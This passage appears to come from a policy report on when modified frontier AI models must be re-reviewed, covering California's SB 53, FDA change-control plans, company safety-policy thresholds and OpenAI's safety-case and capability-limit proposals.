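California's law on frontier models, *SB 53*, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This requirement does not depend on a comparison with the original training compute. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report must appear before or at the time of release. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers who don't comply.

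The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to disclose. It sets no numerical limit for a substantial modification, so these developers can take behaviour into account, but each can also set its own threshold.

Some of the required information would reveal little about a graft. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists a model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and types of output among the contents of the report. An image encoder changes the input, so a model that still answers in text would have the same entry for output, although the encoder may have introduced new risks.

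The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for approving updates in advance. A manufacturer of medical software that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. As set out in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
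- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, which covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Plans are optional. The FDA issued the current guidance in August 2025.

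For example, a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer might plan to add an adapter for each new type of camera. Its plan could specify where the adapters go, which images they are trained on and how accurate the software must remain on the old cameras. It could also require a comparison with the originally authorised version, to catch changes that build up over successive updates. Adding a chatbot that advises patients on treatment would fall outside such a plan.

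This is a good model for inheriting a safety case because the developer and the regulator agree on the permitted changes and the tests before anyone knows the results. It works best for a product with a defined use, such as a skin-cancer detector, because the manufacturer can state what the product must keep doing. A general chatbot has no complete list of the behaviour it must keep. A plan for a chatbot could still cover limited changes, such as adapters for new languages, if it included tests of refusals and dangerous capabilities.

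### Company policies

AI companies also set their own conditions for testing a model again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that companies typically planned evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

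Both companies have since revised these policies, but the old triggers show why a time limit is useful. A 5% graft would fall far short of a fourfold or sixfold compute threshold, but the three- and six-month limits could catch a series of small additions that never reached it. A harmful graft could still remain in use for months before the next assessment, so scheduled assessments can supplement a review of each change but not replace it.

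OpenAI's triggers depend more on capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create new ones. A system that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A graft of any size therefore matters if it takes a model across a threshold. But a graft that weakens refusals without adding capability doesn't cross one, though it can make existing safeguards less effective. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed these thresholds.

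The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜's news summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from a different team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders for research and safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

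The dissenting report would also help in reviewing grafts, because the team that built an extension has an interest in concluding that the old results still apply. However, whether the proposal requires this documentation depends on the type of training, so an image encoder trained only on example answers, without reinforcement learning, would not need it. The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's November description of its safety reviews partly fills that gap, since a model must be reviewed when it moves from research to internal use and when it moves from there to outside users.

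A more recent proposal would set industry-wide thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other evaluations, and leave open how to enforce the limits.

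Perplexity would be a poor trigger for reviewing many grafts, because adding a component such as an image encoder can give a model new abilities while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Other evaluations would therefore have to detect most of the new risks.
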